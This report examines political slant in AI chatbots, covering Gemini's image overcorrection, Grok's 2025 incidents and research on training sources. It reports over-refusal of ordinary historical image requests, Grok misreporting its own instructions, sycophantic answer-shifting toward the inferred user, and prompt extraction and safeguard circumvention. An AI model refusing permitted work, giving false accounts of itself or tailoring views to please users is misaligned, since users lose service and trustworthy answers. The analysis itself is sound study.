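Image models produce slanted results even when developers don't try to correct them. *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026) cites research in which generated surgeons and scientists were male and white more often than real ones. The Washington Post had found that another model, Stable Diffusion XL, showed only non-white people when asked for a person receiving social services, although 63% of food stamp recipients were white.

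A developer who does nothing to correct the skew therefore releases a product with a known fault. On this reading, the data and design explanations are both partly true, because training pictures caused the original skew and Google deliberately corrected for it, but too strongly and in the wrong places. The columnist Parmy Olson, quoted in Reason, called Google's correction "a shoddy job overcorrecting".

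Mitchell gave the fullest explanation in an essay for Time. She argued that Google had foreseen one danger, the over-representation of white people, and applied a single remedy to every request. In her view, it should have listed the likely uses of the tool, including historical pictures, and worked out what each required. Google had fired Mitchell, so she was not a neutral observer, but her criticism matches the fault that Raghavan admitted.

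A later experiment supports her. *Using LLMs as prompt modifier to avoid biases in AI image generators* (2025) had several language models rewrite image prompts to avoid bias. Most of the models handled Vikings and kings of England correctly, but ChatGPT's prompt specified a female pope, and Mistral's model turned three of four English kings into queens. A general instruction to avoid bias was enough to produce mistakes much like Gemini's.

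A clumsy attempt to add variety explains the images of the Founding Fathers well, but it doesn't explain the refusals well, because adding variety to vague requests doesn't require rejecting specific ones. Platformer's writer thought the refusals were a bug, and Raghavan's remark about excessive caution is consistent with that, but neither of them identified the bug.

### The case for haste

Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said the company had "definitely messed up", mostly through "not thorough testing". Dave Willner, a former head of trust and safety at OpenAI, told Platformer that Google's staff probably lacked the resources to do the job properly in the time available. Albergotti also attributed the episode to a technical error by a company rushing to compete, and believed nobody at Google had set out to depict the Pope as a woman.

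Users exposed the problem with ordinary requests, which supports the explanation that Google rushed the release. Testing a few dozen historical prompts would probably have revealed it before launch. But haste explains only why the fault reached the public, not why it went in one political direction, so it has to be combined with one of the other explanations.

Solana's sources also claimed that the Gemini team had received warnings about "overdiversification" before launch. If they were right, Google knew about the problem and released the product anyway, rather than simply failing to look for it. Google has published no test results that would confirm or refute this.

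Speaking separately about text, Brin said that Google did not know why its model "leans left in many cases", that the lean was unintentional, and that other companies' models had the same problem. Google therefore attributed the pictures to its own tuning but had no specific explanation for a left-wing lean in Gemini's written answers.

Hardly anyone in this debate seems to have suggested that Gemini was expressing its own views. The "Anti-White Lunatic" headline comes closest, but the article beneath it attributes the behaviour to preferences coded into the prompts.

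### What did the public believe?

Pollsters do not appear to have published any survey asking people why Gemini drew these pictures, and researchers do not seem to have counted the explanations users gave on social media. The record covers only commentators' views. Posts on X show which complaints spread, and Musk, who owns the site, helped to spread them.

YouGov's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) surveyed 1,073 American adults from 14 to 18 March 2024, about three weeks after the pause. It found that 31% trusted AI a great deal or a fair amount to make unbiased decisions, while 55% trusted it not much or not at all. None of the published questions mentioned Gemini, and without a comparable figure from before the episode, we can't tell whether it affected trust. Fox News' *'Left and woke': Americans blast bias in AI chatbots* interviewed individual Americans after the pause, but a handful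 of interviews can't show how common a view was.

The laboratory study by Shaw and colleagues comes closest to measuring ordinary users' reactions. In it, 29 people made collages with the imitation of Gemini's system and three other interfaces. They tended to reject the imitation's imposed diversity as inaccurate and inauthentic. The study measured how much each interface made participants reflect on their choices, not whom they held responsible. A person could find a picture inaccurate and inauthentic while believing that Google meant well, or without thinking about Google at all.

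## Whom did people blame for Grok's political outputs?

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, an AI company that Elon Musk founded and that his rocket company, SpaceX, now owns. It replies publicly on Musk's social network, X, when users tag it. In 2025 it brought up "white genocide" in conversations about baseball, praised Hitler and looked up Musk's opinions before answering political questions. Journalists, campaigners and members of Congress mostly blamed Musk or xAI, while the company at various times blamed an employee, old code, Grok's users and its training data. As with Gemini, no pollster appears to have asked the wider public who was at fault.

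### The "white genocide" replies of May 2025

For several hours on 14 May 2025, Grok answered unrelated questions on X with remarks about a supposed genocide of white people in South Africa. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) describes a user who asked about a baseball pitcher's pay and got a reply that never mentioned baseball. The reply called the genocide claim "highly debated" and noted that South African courts had rejected it. No evidence supports the claim, but Musk, who is from South Africa, has helped spread it.

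The next day, xAI said someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to Grok's system prompt at about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time, directing Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. According to Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025), the company said this person had bypassed its code review. xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts, stop employees from changing them without review and hire a 24-hour monitoring team.

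The technical cause is clearer than in most disputes about slant. Somebody at xAI wrote an instruction, and the model followed it far too literally. But the company didn't name the person or say whether anyone had asked for the change.

Many commentators suspected Musk. Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI* noted that he had posted several claims about the mistreatment of white South Africans the day after the incident. Gizmodo wrote ironically that it was "a real mystery who tinkered with Grok". The subheading of 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025) generalized the design explanation, calling language models "reflections of the people who program them". None of these articles offered direct evidence that Musk was involved.

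There was a precedent in February, though, when users discovered an instruction for Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI engineer, blamed an xAI employee who had come from OpenAI and hadn't "fully absorbed xAI's culture yet", and said that Musk had played no part. He added that the employee had thought the change would help. This defence is odd because it suggests that someone on the staff believed the company would want Grok to protect Musk.

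In both cases xAI admitted that a person had deliberately slanted the answers and denied only that the company had wanted it. Under the path model, the intention then belongs to an individual, but the company is still responsible for failing to prevent the act. By May it was also harder to call that failure unforeseeable, because something very similar had happened three months earlier.

### The antisemitic posts of July 2025

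In June 2025, Musk complained that Grok was "parroting legacy media" when it cited data showing right-wing political violence was more common than left-wing violence. He then asked X users for "politically incorrect" facts to use in training, and many of the replies were false. On 4 July, he announced that xAI had improved Grok significantly. That weekend, the company told Grok in its published prompt to assume that viewpoints from the media were biased and not to shy away from politically incorrect claims.

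Users noticed a change in Grok almost immediately. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported that they were accusing it of tilting to the right again, after it told one person that electing more Democrats would be "detrimental" and cited the conservative Heritage Foundation.

On 8 July, Grok linked Jewish surnames to "anti-white" activism, recommended Hitler as the person to deal with it and called itself "MechaHitler". NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) reports that xAI removed the instruction about political incorrectness the same day.

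Over the next four days, Musk and his company gave three explanations:

- On 9 July, Musk wrote that Grok had been "too compliant to user prompts" and too easy to manipulate.
- On 12 July, xAI apologised and blamed an update that had made Grok draw on X users' posts, including extremist ones. The Blaze quotes its statement that the fault lay in outdated code and was "independent of the underlying language model".
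- Also on 12 July, Musk complained that he had spent hours trying to fix the problem through the system prompt, but that too much "garbage" was coming in "at the foundation model level". Maginative reproduces the post.

In his second explanation, Musk blamed the training data, which contradicts the company's statement that the model itself was not at fault. All three accounts could still be partly right. A model trained on a lot of extremist text will imitate extremist posts more readily once it is instructed to match their tone, and users who notice will goad it. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, similarly told NPR that he wasn't surprised a model first trained on unfiltered online text had produced such posts, and that he thought the changes to Grok had encouraged them.

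Aaron Reichlin-Melnick of the American Immigration Council blamed the prompts Musk had put in, which he wrote "turned it into an antisemitism machine", as Marcus reports in *Elon Musk's Grok AI echoes antisemitic tropes after latest 'politically incorrect' update*. The timing doesn't quite support this. According to xAI, the faulty update went live at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July and ran for 16 hours, which matches the timing of the worst posts. The published prompt line about political incorrectness was at least a day older. xAI also kept a milder version of that line in later prompts, so it evidently didn't consider the idea itself dangerous.

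The outdated code was still xAI's, however, and it pointed in the same political direction. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* reports that this code, too, told Grok not to fear political incorrectness and not to follow mainstream opinion blindly. The article calls the company's account a flimsy excuse and blames the affair on Musk's attempts to build his own politics into the model.

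The Atlantic had argued that xAI's researchers gave Grok their values and clear instructions, and that its turning into a neo-Nazi "speaks volumes". Albergotti (2025), in *X lost its CEO, but it hasn't lost Musk*, replied that a company can try to teach a model one set of values and get the reverse, as Google had with Gemini. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks Musk wanted his chatbot to praise Hitler, but it doesn't address the more modest charge that he wanted a chatbot less restrained by liberal opinion, and that his company removed the restraints without checking what would happen.

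### The letter from Congress

Sixteen members of Congress blamed xAI in a letter to Musk on 21 July 2025. They called the company's failure to take "reasonable measures" against hate speech "reckless, unacceptable, and antisemitic" and wrote that Grok had repeated one neo-Nazi trope more than 100 times in an hour (U.S. Senate, 2025). Most of them were Democrats, but the Republicans James Lankford and Chris Smith also signed.

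The letter's central accusation is that xAI had "clear and significant gaps" in how it developed and reviewed its models before release. It contains no claim that Musk or anyone else at the company intended the posts, so in the path model this is blame for an unintentional harm.

The signatories also asked what xAI did to keep antisemitic material out of its training data, whether its tests had shown any sign of the problem before the July update and, if so, why the company released the update. They raised the possibility of intent by asking whether xAI planned any version of Grok for which antisemitic comments would be "a feature rather than a bug".

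The letter's signatories also reject the excuse of rogue staff. Grok had posted in May that it was "skeptical" that the Nazis murdered six million Jews, and the signatories complain that xAI blamed this and other antisemitic comments on unauthorised modifications. They may have overstated what xAI said, since The Decoder (2025) reported in May that the company had not made clear whether the Holocaust post was connected to the altered prompt. But their argument doesn't depend on what xAI said, because a company that lets someone rewrite its chatbot's instructions unnoticed has a gap in its review process, whoever made the change.

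### Grok 4 and Musk's opinions

xAI released a new model, Grok 4, the day after the antisemitic posts. Users soon found that when they asked its opinion on a controversial subject, it sometimes searched X for Musk's. The programmer Simon Willison reproduced this on his first attempt. Willison (2025), in *Grok*, describes asking which side the model supported in the conflict between Israel and the Palestinians, with a one-word answer. Grok 4 searched for Musk's posts on the subject and answered "Israel".

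Anyone could see Grok 4 searching for Elon Musk's views, because it displays some of the intermediate text it generates before an answer. Engadget's *Grok 4 reportedly checks Elon Musk's views before offering its opinion* quotes the line "alignment with Elon Musk's view is considered". Techdirt's *Twitter Is Dead, X Is Elon's Personal Propaganda Platform* (2025) called the searches the "real smoking gun", more revealing than Grok's praise of Hitler.

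Willison thought there was a good chance that nobody had intended Grok 4 to look up Musk's views. He got the model to print its system prompt and the instructions for its search tool, and neither mentioned Musk. On controversial questions, the prompt told the model to find sources representing all sides. Willison's best guess was that the model had information that xAI built it and that Musk owns xAI, and so searched for Musk's view when a user demanded an opinion.

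Grok behaved differently after small changes in wording, which supported Willison's doubt that it had been secretly ordered to follow Musk. Such an order would probably have worked more reliably. When Willison asked whom "one" should support instead of whom Grok supported, he got a long table of arguments for each side. Another user's Grok looked for its own earlier statements, found none on X, searched the web and chose "Palestine".

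On 15 July, xAI gave much the same account as Willison. It said the model reasoned that it had no opinion as an AI, then searched for what xAI or Musk had said in order "to align itself with the company". In a note in the revised prompt, reported by The Decoder (2025), xAI wrote that this was not "the desired policy for a truth-seeking AI" and that a fix to the model itself was on the way. Outsiders can check only part of this account. The Journal's *Musk's latest Grok chatbot searches for billionaire mogul's views before answering questions* notes that xAI had published no technical explanation of Grok 4 at its launch.

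If xAI's account is right, none of the three explanations fits well. Nobody told the model to defer to Musk, the answer didn't require a slant in its training text, and its reasoning began with a statement that it had no view. The answer still followed Musk's politics, and xAI would probably have found this by testing a few controversial questions before the launch. To fix the problem, xAI told Grok to give its "own reasoned perspective" when asked about such preferences. Users who now read a political answer as Grok's personal opinion are therefore responding partly to a style that xAI requested.

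### Incidents since then

Grok's later statements about Musk ranged from extreme praise to extreme hostility. InternetUA's *Grok звинуватив Ілона Маска у педофілії та закликав його вбити* (2026) describes an earlier period when Grok rated him more brilliant than Isaac Newton and a better role model than Jesus. In August 2026, users provoked it into making false accusations against Musk and calling for violence against him. Musk is unlikely to have wanted these hostile outputs, and the users' provocation can explain them without any assumption about his intentions.

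Convovo's midterm test, in which Grok named Republicans in 92% of its choices, looks more like evidence of a lasting political lean. A photo caption in IBTimes UK's *Grok Picks Republicans in 92% of US Election Races* (2026) says Musk's support for Republican-aligned groups "adds political context" to the result. The test did not examine Musk's influence, so readers have to draw the connection themselves.

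The details suggest that web search was at least partly responsible. 林 (2026), in *AI也有政黨傾向？*, reports that the 92% figure excludes 375 refusals among Grok's 1,437 responses. When Convovo switched off search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times it was asked in 441 of 479 races. The consumer versions of Grok and ChatGPT declined to answer the original question. Begeek's *Une étude pointe les biais électoraux du chatbot d'Elon Musk* (2026) reports that Grok relied notably on conservative sources.

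Grok's reliance on search doesn't absolve the developer, which set up the search tool. According to Begeek, the researchers also noticed that some of Grok's requests contained additional instructions that users could not see. The published prompts may therefore not include everything the model receives.

A lawsuit may eventually reveal more about what xAI knew in 2025. Сизов (2026), in *xAI звільнила інженера, що підняв тривогу щодо безпеки Grok*, reports that Devin Kim, an engineer who left xAI in September 2025, is suing the company, alleging that it dismissed him over his safety complaints. Kim says he repeatedly warned that xAI was neglecting safety and worried that Grok might stir up discrimination. According to the suit, he worked on re-evaluating Grok's political bias after its Hitler posts in July. If internal records confirm Kim's allegations, xAI will find it difficult to argue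 that it could not have foreseen those posts.

### Why suspicion falls on Musk

Everyone who follows the subject knows that Musk owns Grok, whereas few people could name the person responsible for Gemini's politics. Musk has also made Grok's politics a selling point, so a reader who sees a right-wing answer from it doesn't have to guess at a motive. *Musk, xAI tout newest Grok update as only 'non-woke' platform* (Miller, 2026) reports that in March 2026 he called the latest version "BASED", internet slang for being unafraid to offend liberal opinion.

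Grok's published prompts help people trace its outputs to its developer's instructions. With Gemini, outsiders had to infer that hidden software was rewriting users' requests, but in July 2025 reporters could read the new line about political incorrectness in Grok's prompt and compare it with what Grok then posted. Alex Mahadevan of the Poynter Institute, a journalism school, told Czopek that a single sentence in a prompt can fundamentally change how such systems respond. Publishing prompts can also count in a developer's favour, as it did when Willison looked for an instruction to consult Musk and found none.

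Musk complained about Grok's answers in June, xAI changed the prompt in July, and the answers then moved to the right. The writer Max Read, quoted in Platformer, thought such interventions would encourage "a political, rather than a mystical, understanding of artificial intelligence", so that people would be as suspicious of a chatbot as of a newspaper or cable channel.

This kind of evidence is easy to overrate because people remember complaints that came before a visible change and forget those that achieved nothing. Musk had been promising an anti-woke chatbot since well before 2025, and Grok disappointed him for much of that time.

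### Grok's left-leaning answers

In an early incident described by Tangermann in Futurism, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, asked Grok who would make the better president, got the answer "Kamala Harris" and taunted Musk with it. Platformer found in May 2025 that Grok often contradicted Musk on immigration and transgender issues. The Washington Post test and the readers surveyed for *AI's Political Architecture* also found a left lean in Grok's answers.

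In November 2025, a writer for the conservative site PJ Media (2025) showed Grok a California ballot on Proposition 50, a redistricting measure that Democrats supported. Grok said that it couldn't vote for the user but would mark "YES", based on what it called a truth-seeking view.

Musk blames this tendency on mainstream training data, an explanation that is plausible and also convenient for him. Critics of OpenAI and Google rarely accept the same explanation for those companies' chatbots. Perhaps people generally think a slant is deliberate when it matches the owner's politics and accidental when it doesn't. No study of Grok has tested this, but the press coverage is consistent with it.

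Grok's left-leaning answers show that Musk doesn't fully control it, but they don't rule out that he is trying to. Someone could reasonably blame the training data for Grok's usual lean and Musk for the sudden departures from it.

The company's longest-lasting defence has been to blame users. In November 2026, Oregon and Virginia sued over sexualised images made with Grok, which had nothing to do with political slant. *Elon Musk's SpaceX sued over allegations Grok made child sex abuse images* (Silverman, 2026) quotes the response from the company, by then renamed SpaceX Super Intelligence, that the people responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards". This defence partly holds for the July 2025 posts, because users did bait Grok into writing Nazi slogans, but it does not hold for the May replies, which appeared under questions about baseball and television.

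### Asking Grok to explain itself

Many people responded to these incidents by questioning Grok, whose answers varied in accuracy. In February 2025, Grok told users that its instructions excluded sources critical of Musk and Trump, and an xAI engineer confirmed it. In May, it told some users that its "creators" had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. But when CNBC asked whether its programming made it discuss the subject, Grok said no, according to eWeek. The company's statement soon showed that the denial was wrong, but until then readers had no way to tell which reply was true.

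The sociologist Zeynep Tufekci also asked, and Grok gave her what it presented as the text of the altered prompt. Platformer mentioned this but warned that chatbots invent things and that nobody should trust them on this point. A model can sometimes repeat the instructions in its prompt, but it has no comparable access to its developer's reasons for writing them or to how its training shaped its answers.

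In July, the journalist Jane Coaston asked Grok when it had started having its antisemitic beliefs. Marcus quotes Grok's reply, which said it had "always noticed patterns" but had begun pointing them out openly with its July update. The reply explains the outputs partly as Grok's own views and partly as the result of a change by its developer. When another user asked whether Musk's update had made Grok more antisemitic, Grok denied it. Reporters quoted such replies much as they would quote a politician's.

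Grok's account on X adds to the confusion because xAI uses it for company announcements. A post there on 8 July said that "we" were working to remove the inappropriate posts. Marcus attributed those words to the Grok team, while Czopek attributed them to Grok. The 12 July apology also appeared there, and The Blaze reported it as Grok's own. A reader could easily conclude that the chatbot itself had misbehaved, reflected and said sorry, and overlook the company's role.

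Headlines encourage people to treat Grok as someone with a position of its own. *Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, November 2026) presented an unflattering answer as the chatbot's rebuke of its owner, a joke that depends on seeing Grok that way. Writers can use this language without believing it, just as people can say a car "refuses" to start without thinking it has a will.

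### How people on X treat Grok

Records of ordinary use show the same habit on a larger scale. *@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 182,707 conversations involving Grok from March to October 2025, with about 1.1 million posts. Users often brought Grok into political disputes as a judge. One asked which of three Nigerian presidential candidates it would choose on competence, capacity and credibility, and Grok picked Peter Obi. Another, evidently willing to take Grok's word about its own owner's conduct, asked why Musk was helping the Turkish government silence the opposition, and then whether X was against freedom.

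People consulted Grok but did not treat it as an equal. Its posts received about 8% fewer likes and 37% fewer replies than human posts in the same conversation. The researchers suggest that users will question and argue with Grok but see little point in showing it social approval.

Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026), in *Asking Grok*, sorted 169,137 requests to Grok from March to May 2025 by purpose. The largest group, 37%, asked for information, and 18% asked Grok to verify a claim. About one in eight fell under debate, with questions such as "Who is right?" and "What do you think about this?" Politics came up in 38% of the exchanges. Most users in the sample (77%) called on Grok only once.

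These questions reveal little about what people think Grok is. *Fact-check?* (2026), another study of requests to Grok, notes in its instructions for sorting posts that the wording is almost always a bare "is this true?" and doesn't indicate the user's stance. A person may ask that because they think Grok is impartial, because it is the most convenient tool, or because they hope it will humiliate an opponent.

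In a small study, *Using Grok to Avoid Personal Attacks While Correcting Misinformation on X*, Caramancion (2026) compared 50 corrections that people wrote themselves with 50 in which they called on Grok. Personal attacks followed 36 of the human corrections and none of those made with Grok. Caramancion suggests that users shift responsibility for the judgement to Grok, so the person being corrected has nobody to be angry with.

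This striking difference may have a simpler explanation, which is that asking a chatbot whether a claim is true is more polite than calling the claim false. The study also counted only insults aimed at the user who made the correction, so it would have missed replies calling Grok a liar or Musk's puppet. Those replies would show whom people blame when they dislike what Grok says.

### Grok's reputation in Britain

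YouGov figures published in 2026 show that the British public thinks badly of Grok. YouGov surveys UK adults daily about AI brands and gives each brand a net score between −100 and +100.

| Measure | Grok | Average AI brand |
|---|---|---|
| General impression | −22.4 | −1.2 |
| Accuracy | −19.6 | −3.6 |
| Effect on how users feel | −14.5 | −1.5 |
| Would recommend it | −20.7 | −2.2 |

YouGov says the cause could be Grok's association with Musk, its controversies or both, and YouGov's data cannot separate them. The controversies include deepfakes, military use and antisemitic posts, and none of the four measures concerns political slant. A survey could estimate how much of the hostility comes from Grok's name by showing some people its answers under that name and others the same answers under an invented one. Even that survey could not separate Musk's reputation from Grok's, because many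 people have formed their opinion of the chatbot from news stories that focus on him.

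## Where does the slant come from, as far as researchers can tell?

Researchers have traced political slant both to the text that models learn from and to the training that follows, but they disagree about how much each contributes. Most of their evidence comes from open models, which anyone can download and retrain. A few of these models also come with their training text. Nobody outside OpenAI can check what text ChatGPT learned from, so conclusions about the best-known chatbots are partly extrapolation.

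### The text models learn from

One way to test the data explanation is to train a model on partisan text and see whether its answers change. Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) did this with two early language models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, in *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*. After filtering out hateful material, they further pretrained the models on news articles or Reddit posts from the left, the right or neither. They then scored the models on the Political Compass test, a 62-statement quiz with an economic and a social scale, each running from −10 to 10.

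Left-wing text generally moved the models left, and right-wing text moved them right. Left-wing Reddit posts shifted RoBERTa from 2.97 to −3.03 on the social scale, but most of the shifts were small. The experiment showed that partisan text can cause a slant, but it did not establish whether ordinary training text is partisan.

Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, sampled documents from the training text of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. They used two language models to classify the documents as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. About 95% of the pretraining documents were neutral. Among the rest, the ratio of left-leaning to right-leaning documents ranged from 1.66 to 2.55, depending on the collection. The ratio was higher in two collections used for OLMo's post-training, at 4.46 and 6.28.

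Language models may be biased in what they classify as left-leaning, but when the researchers checked the sorting against human labels, they found it had missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones. The true imbalance may therefore be larger than measured. A separate count based on the known leanings of news outlets also tilted left.

The models' positions on eight policy areas, such as migration and welfare, closely followed the balance of the text, with an average correlation of 0.88 (1 would be a perfect match). *Better Aligned with Survey Respondents or Training Data?* (2025) reports a similar match on 32 US Supreme Court cases, where the models' answers reflected their training text but did not correlate strongly with public opinion. These are correlations, and eight policy areas is a small sample. For Pythia, the match was weaker and could be due to chance.

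The best causal evidence concerns governments rather than parties. For *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Nature, 2026), Waight, Yang and colleagues searched a large open collection of web text for material that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. They found it in 1.64% of the Chinese-language documents, and in up to 24% of those mentioning political leaders or institutions. They then gave Llama 2, an open model from Meta, extra pretraining on such material. After as few as 6,400 documents, nearly 80% of its answers to questions in Chinese were more favourable to the government than the original model's.

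Commercial chatbots behave as if they had learned from similar text. Nine people compared answers to the same questions about China's leaders and institutions, and judged the Chinese-language answer more favourable than the English one in 75.3% of comparisons. Across 37 countries, models gave more pro-government answers in the languages of countries with less press freedom. State media can make up a large share of the text available in smaller languages, as much as 17.8% of web data for Uyghur, according to *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026).

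The data explanation is only partly true here. Although the developers probably didn't intend their chatbots to favour Beijing, the Chinese government intended its media to do so.

### What changes in post-training

In *The Political Preferences of LLMs*, Rozado (2024) gave 11 political quizzes to 24 chatbots and five base models, which had been through pretraining only. Nearly all the quizzes placed the chatbots left of centre, while the base models scored close to the middle. This suggested that post-training had created the slant.

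The base models scored in the middle, but so would anyone answering at random. They gave no usable answer 42% of the time, and their scores were hard to tell apart from random ones, so Rozado called this part of the study inconclusive. Pretraining might leave a political lean that only becomes visible once a model has learned to answer questions.

Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models*, made a better comparison by putting policy questions from a large US election survey to the base and post-trained versions of three open models. They repeated each question and reversed the order of the options. On their scale, strong Democrats averaged about −3 and strong Republicans about +4. The base versions mostly scored near the centre, and the post-trained versions scored 1.0 to 3.4 points further left, close to the strong Democrats. The base versions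 usually gave the same answer when the options were reversed, so they weren't just guessing. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that post-training introduced the slant or greatly amplified it.

Ceron and colleagues, by contrast, found that OLMo's base model already leaned the same way as its post-trained versions. The two results may be compatible. A base model with a weak, inconsistent left lean would score near the centre, and its score would move left if post-training made its answers more consistent. In that case, the direction of the lean would come from pretraining and much of its strength from post-training. However, OLMo is the only one of these models whose training text researchers have examined from both stages.

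Quizzes may also exaggerate the slant. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) had Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, complete 84 sentences before and after post-training. Before post-training, its completions took sides in both directions. In one, Medicare for All would "be a disaster for the American people", and in another, abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege". After post-training, its completions were balanced descriptions on every political topic. Tam suggests that earlier studies may have found a left lean because they forced models to agree or disagree, which rules out a balanced answer. *Whose Side Are You On?* (2026) likewise found that neutral answers became more common after post-training in three model families, rising from 3.1% to 22.1% for Google's Gemma.

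Forced choices can't fully explain the slant, though. Aldahoul and colleagues gave five newer chatbots real political questions that people had asked ChatGPT, without restricting how they could answer. Three AI judges classed 64% to 80% of each chatbot's answers as neutral. Among the rest, liberal answers outnumbered conservative ones for all five chatbots, including Grok. The judges often disagreed, so the exact figures are uncertain.

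### How a lean can arise that nobody ordered

Raters can't judge every answer a model produces during training, so developers use the raters' rankings to train a second model, called a reward model, which scores answers by how much it predicts people would like them. *Ethics and Persuasion in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the reward model as a way of automating human judgement. Developers then train the chatbot to produce answers that score highly.

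This procedure can turn a mild preference into a strong habit. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for what the training approximates:

new probability of an answer ∝ original probability × e^(β × score)

β is how hard the developer pushes the model towards high scores. Suppose a model is equally likely to give a warm answer or a legalistic one to a question about immigration, and raters prefer the warm one 60% of the time. Under the standard method of turning comparisons into scores, the warm answer scores higher by the logarithm of 60/40, or about 0.41. If β is 1, the trained chatbot gives the warm answer 60% of the time, which matches the raters' preference. If β is 10, it gives that answer 98% of the time.

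Nobody in this example wrote a rule about immigration, and the raters may have been thinking only about tone. But a reader who supports strict enforcement would get the warm answer almost every time and could reasonably suspect a policy behind it.

Raters' own politics can also carry over into a model. *Hope vs. Hate* (2025) trained separate models on labels that Republicans, Democrats and independents had given to online comments about LGBTQ+ news, and the models reproduced some of the differences between the groups. The size of this effect in commercial chatbots is unknown, because labelling comments differs from ranking a chatbot's answers and companies rarely disclose their raters' politics.

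Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024), in *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, tested reward models for political slant. They used a language model to help write 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements, and found that three publicly available reward models scored the left-leaning statements higher on average. They then tried to eliminate the influence of raters' preferences by training new reward models to tell true statements from false ones, using everyday facts, science questions and similar material with the political content removed. The new models still favoured the left-leaning statements in 11 of 12 cases.

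A difference in how often left-leaning and right-leaning statements are true might explain a slant to the left on climate change. It doesn't explain as well why the slant in these models was much stronger on labour unions, where the parties disagree largely about interests and values. On taxation and the death penalty, the models slightly favoured the right. Fulay and colleagues also tested whether true statements and left-leaning ones shared a style of wording, found little support for the idea, and left the cause open.

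A possible answer comes from a later finding by Christian and colleagues that a reward model, which developers build from an existing language model, keeps some of what that model learned in pretraining. They cite two reward models that one developer had trained on the same human preferences. When scoring one-word answers to a question about the greatest thing ever, the one built on Google's Gemma gave its highest scores to variations of "Love", and the one built on Meta's Llama to variations of "Freedom". The difference persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. This isn't a test of political slant, because neither word belongs to the left or the right, but it does mean that raters aren't the only source of a reward model's values.

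A slant can also spread from one subject to another. In *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-4.1 extra training on sets of 50 to 200 harmless-looking examples. Economics answers with a right-wing slant, written in dry academic prose, moved the model to the right on criminal justice and the environment, and left-wing versions moved it to the left. Even economics answers written to be balanced moved it somewhat to the right. After training on snobbish praise of classical music, the model answered a question about transgender people by stating that surgery cannot change a person's sex.

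A company could therefore give its chatbot a political slant while trying to improve its business advice. Commercial post-training uses far more varied material than these experiments did, which probably dilutes the effect. However, the effect persisted when the researchers mixed in generic examples.

### Do models hold political views of their own?

If a model holds a political opinion, its answer shouldn't depend much on who is asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* describes a test of this on six models in April 2026, with 30,990 responses. The main comparison used 500 survey questions on which Democrats and Republicans differ most. The researchers kept the questions the same and changed only a sentence about the person asking.

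| How the question began | Share of answers closer to Democrats than to Republicans |
|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% |
| "As a progressive Democrat, I want your view" | 85–93% |
| "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" | 14–43% |

The rightward shift was on average 8.0 times the leftward one, measured by how far the answers moved towards each party's answers. The imbalance is smaller in percentage points (28 to 62 rightward, against 10 to 17 leftward), and answers already close to the Democrats' have less room to move left.

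The researchers also suspected that the usual left lean came partly from the models adapting to the sort of person who gives chatbots political quizzes. On 30 of the questions, they asked the models which answer the person asking wanted to hear. When that person gave no introduction, the models named the Democratic answer 75% of the time, nearly as often as when the person claimed to be progressive (87%). Asked separately who was likely to be asking, the models almost always described a researcher, pollster or academic.

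If a model changes sides after a user's one-sentence introduction, it doesn't have much of an opinion. Someone who thinks models do have views could reply that people also adapt what they say to their listeners. The introduction is also ambiguous. A model could read "as a conservative Republican" as an instruction to answer like one, and the researchers accept that this probably explains part of the shift.

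The most useful evidence for such a defender is a smaller check in the same study. The answers hardly changed when the person asking was an "ordinary American", a student or a retiree. So the model leaned left even when it was told something about the user, but not the user's politics.

The researchers also point out that the models furthest to the left by default moved furthest to the right for the conservative, whereas a model with firm left-wing views should have resisted. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because if all six models ended up in roughly the same place, those that started furthest left had to move the most.

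A model's average position can also be misleading, because extreme views in opposite directions can average out to a moderate one. Aldahoul and colleagues compared 43 models with members of Congress, Supreme Court justices and voters. Next to members of Congress, the models looked moderate on the main party divide. But Mistral Large, for example, took liberal positions on health care, immigration and abortion and a strongly conservative one on policing.

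The models' extreme positions only partly offset one another. About half of their positions on individual issues were more liberal than the average strong Democrat's, and only about 3% were more conservative than the average strong Republican's. Every model was on the Democratic side when compared with voters rather than politicians.

Most voters hold an odd mixture of positions, so holding one doesn't rule out real opinions. On the survey questions, the models were more consistent than most voters. The researchers scored each conservative answer +1 and each liberal answer −1 and calculated the variance, which is 0 for someone who always takes the same side and 1 for someone who is evenly split. The models averaged 0.60, strong partisans 0.61 and the median voter 0.79. A model with a variance of 0.60 goes against its usual side on about eight or nine of the survey's 46 questions.

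This consistency disappeared when the researchers asked the models to decide Supreme Court cases. The models agreed with the two camps of justices about equally often. Aldahoul and colleagues suggest this may be because the political direction of a case is rarely obvious from its description. A person with firm principles might apply them anyway, but many voters would probably be no more consistent than the models.

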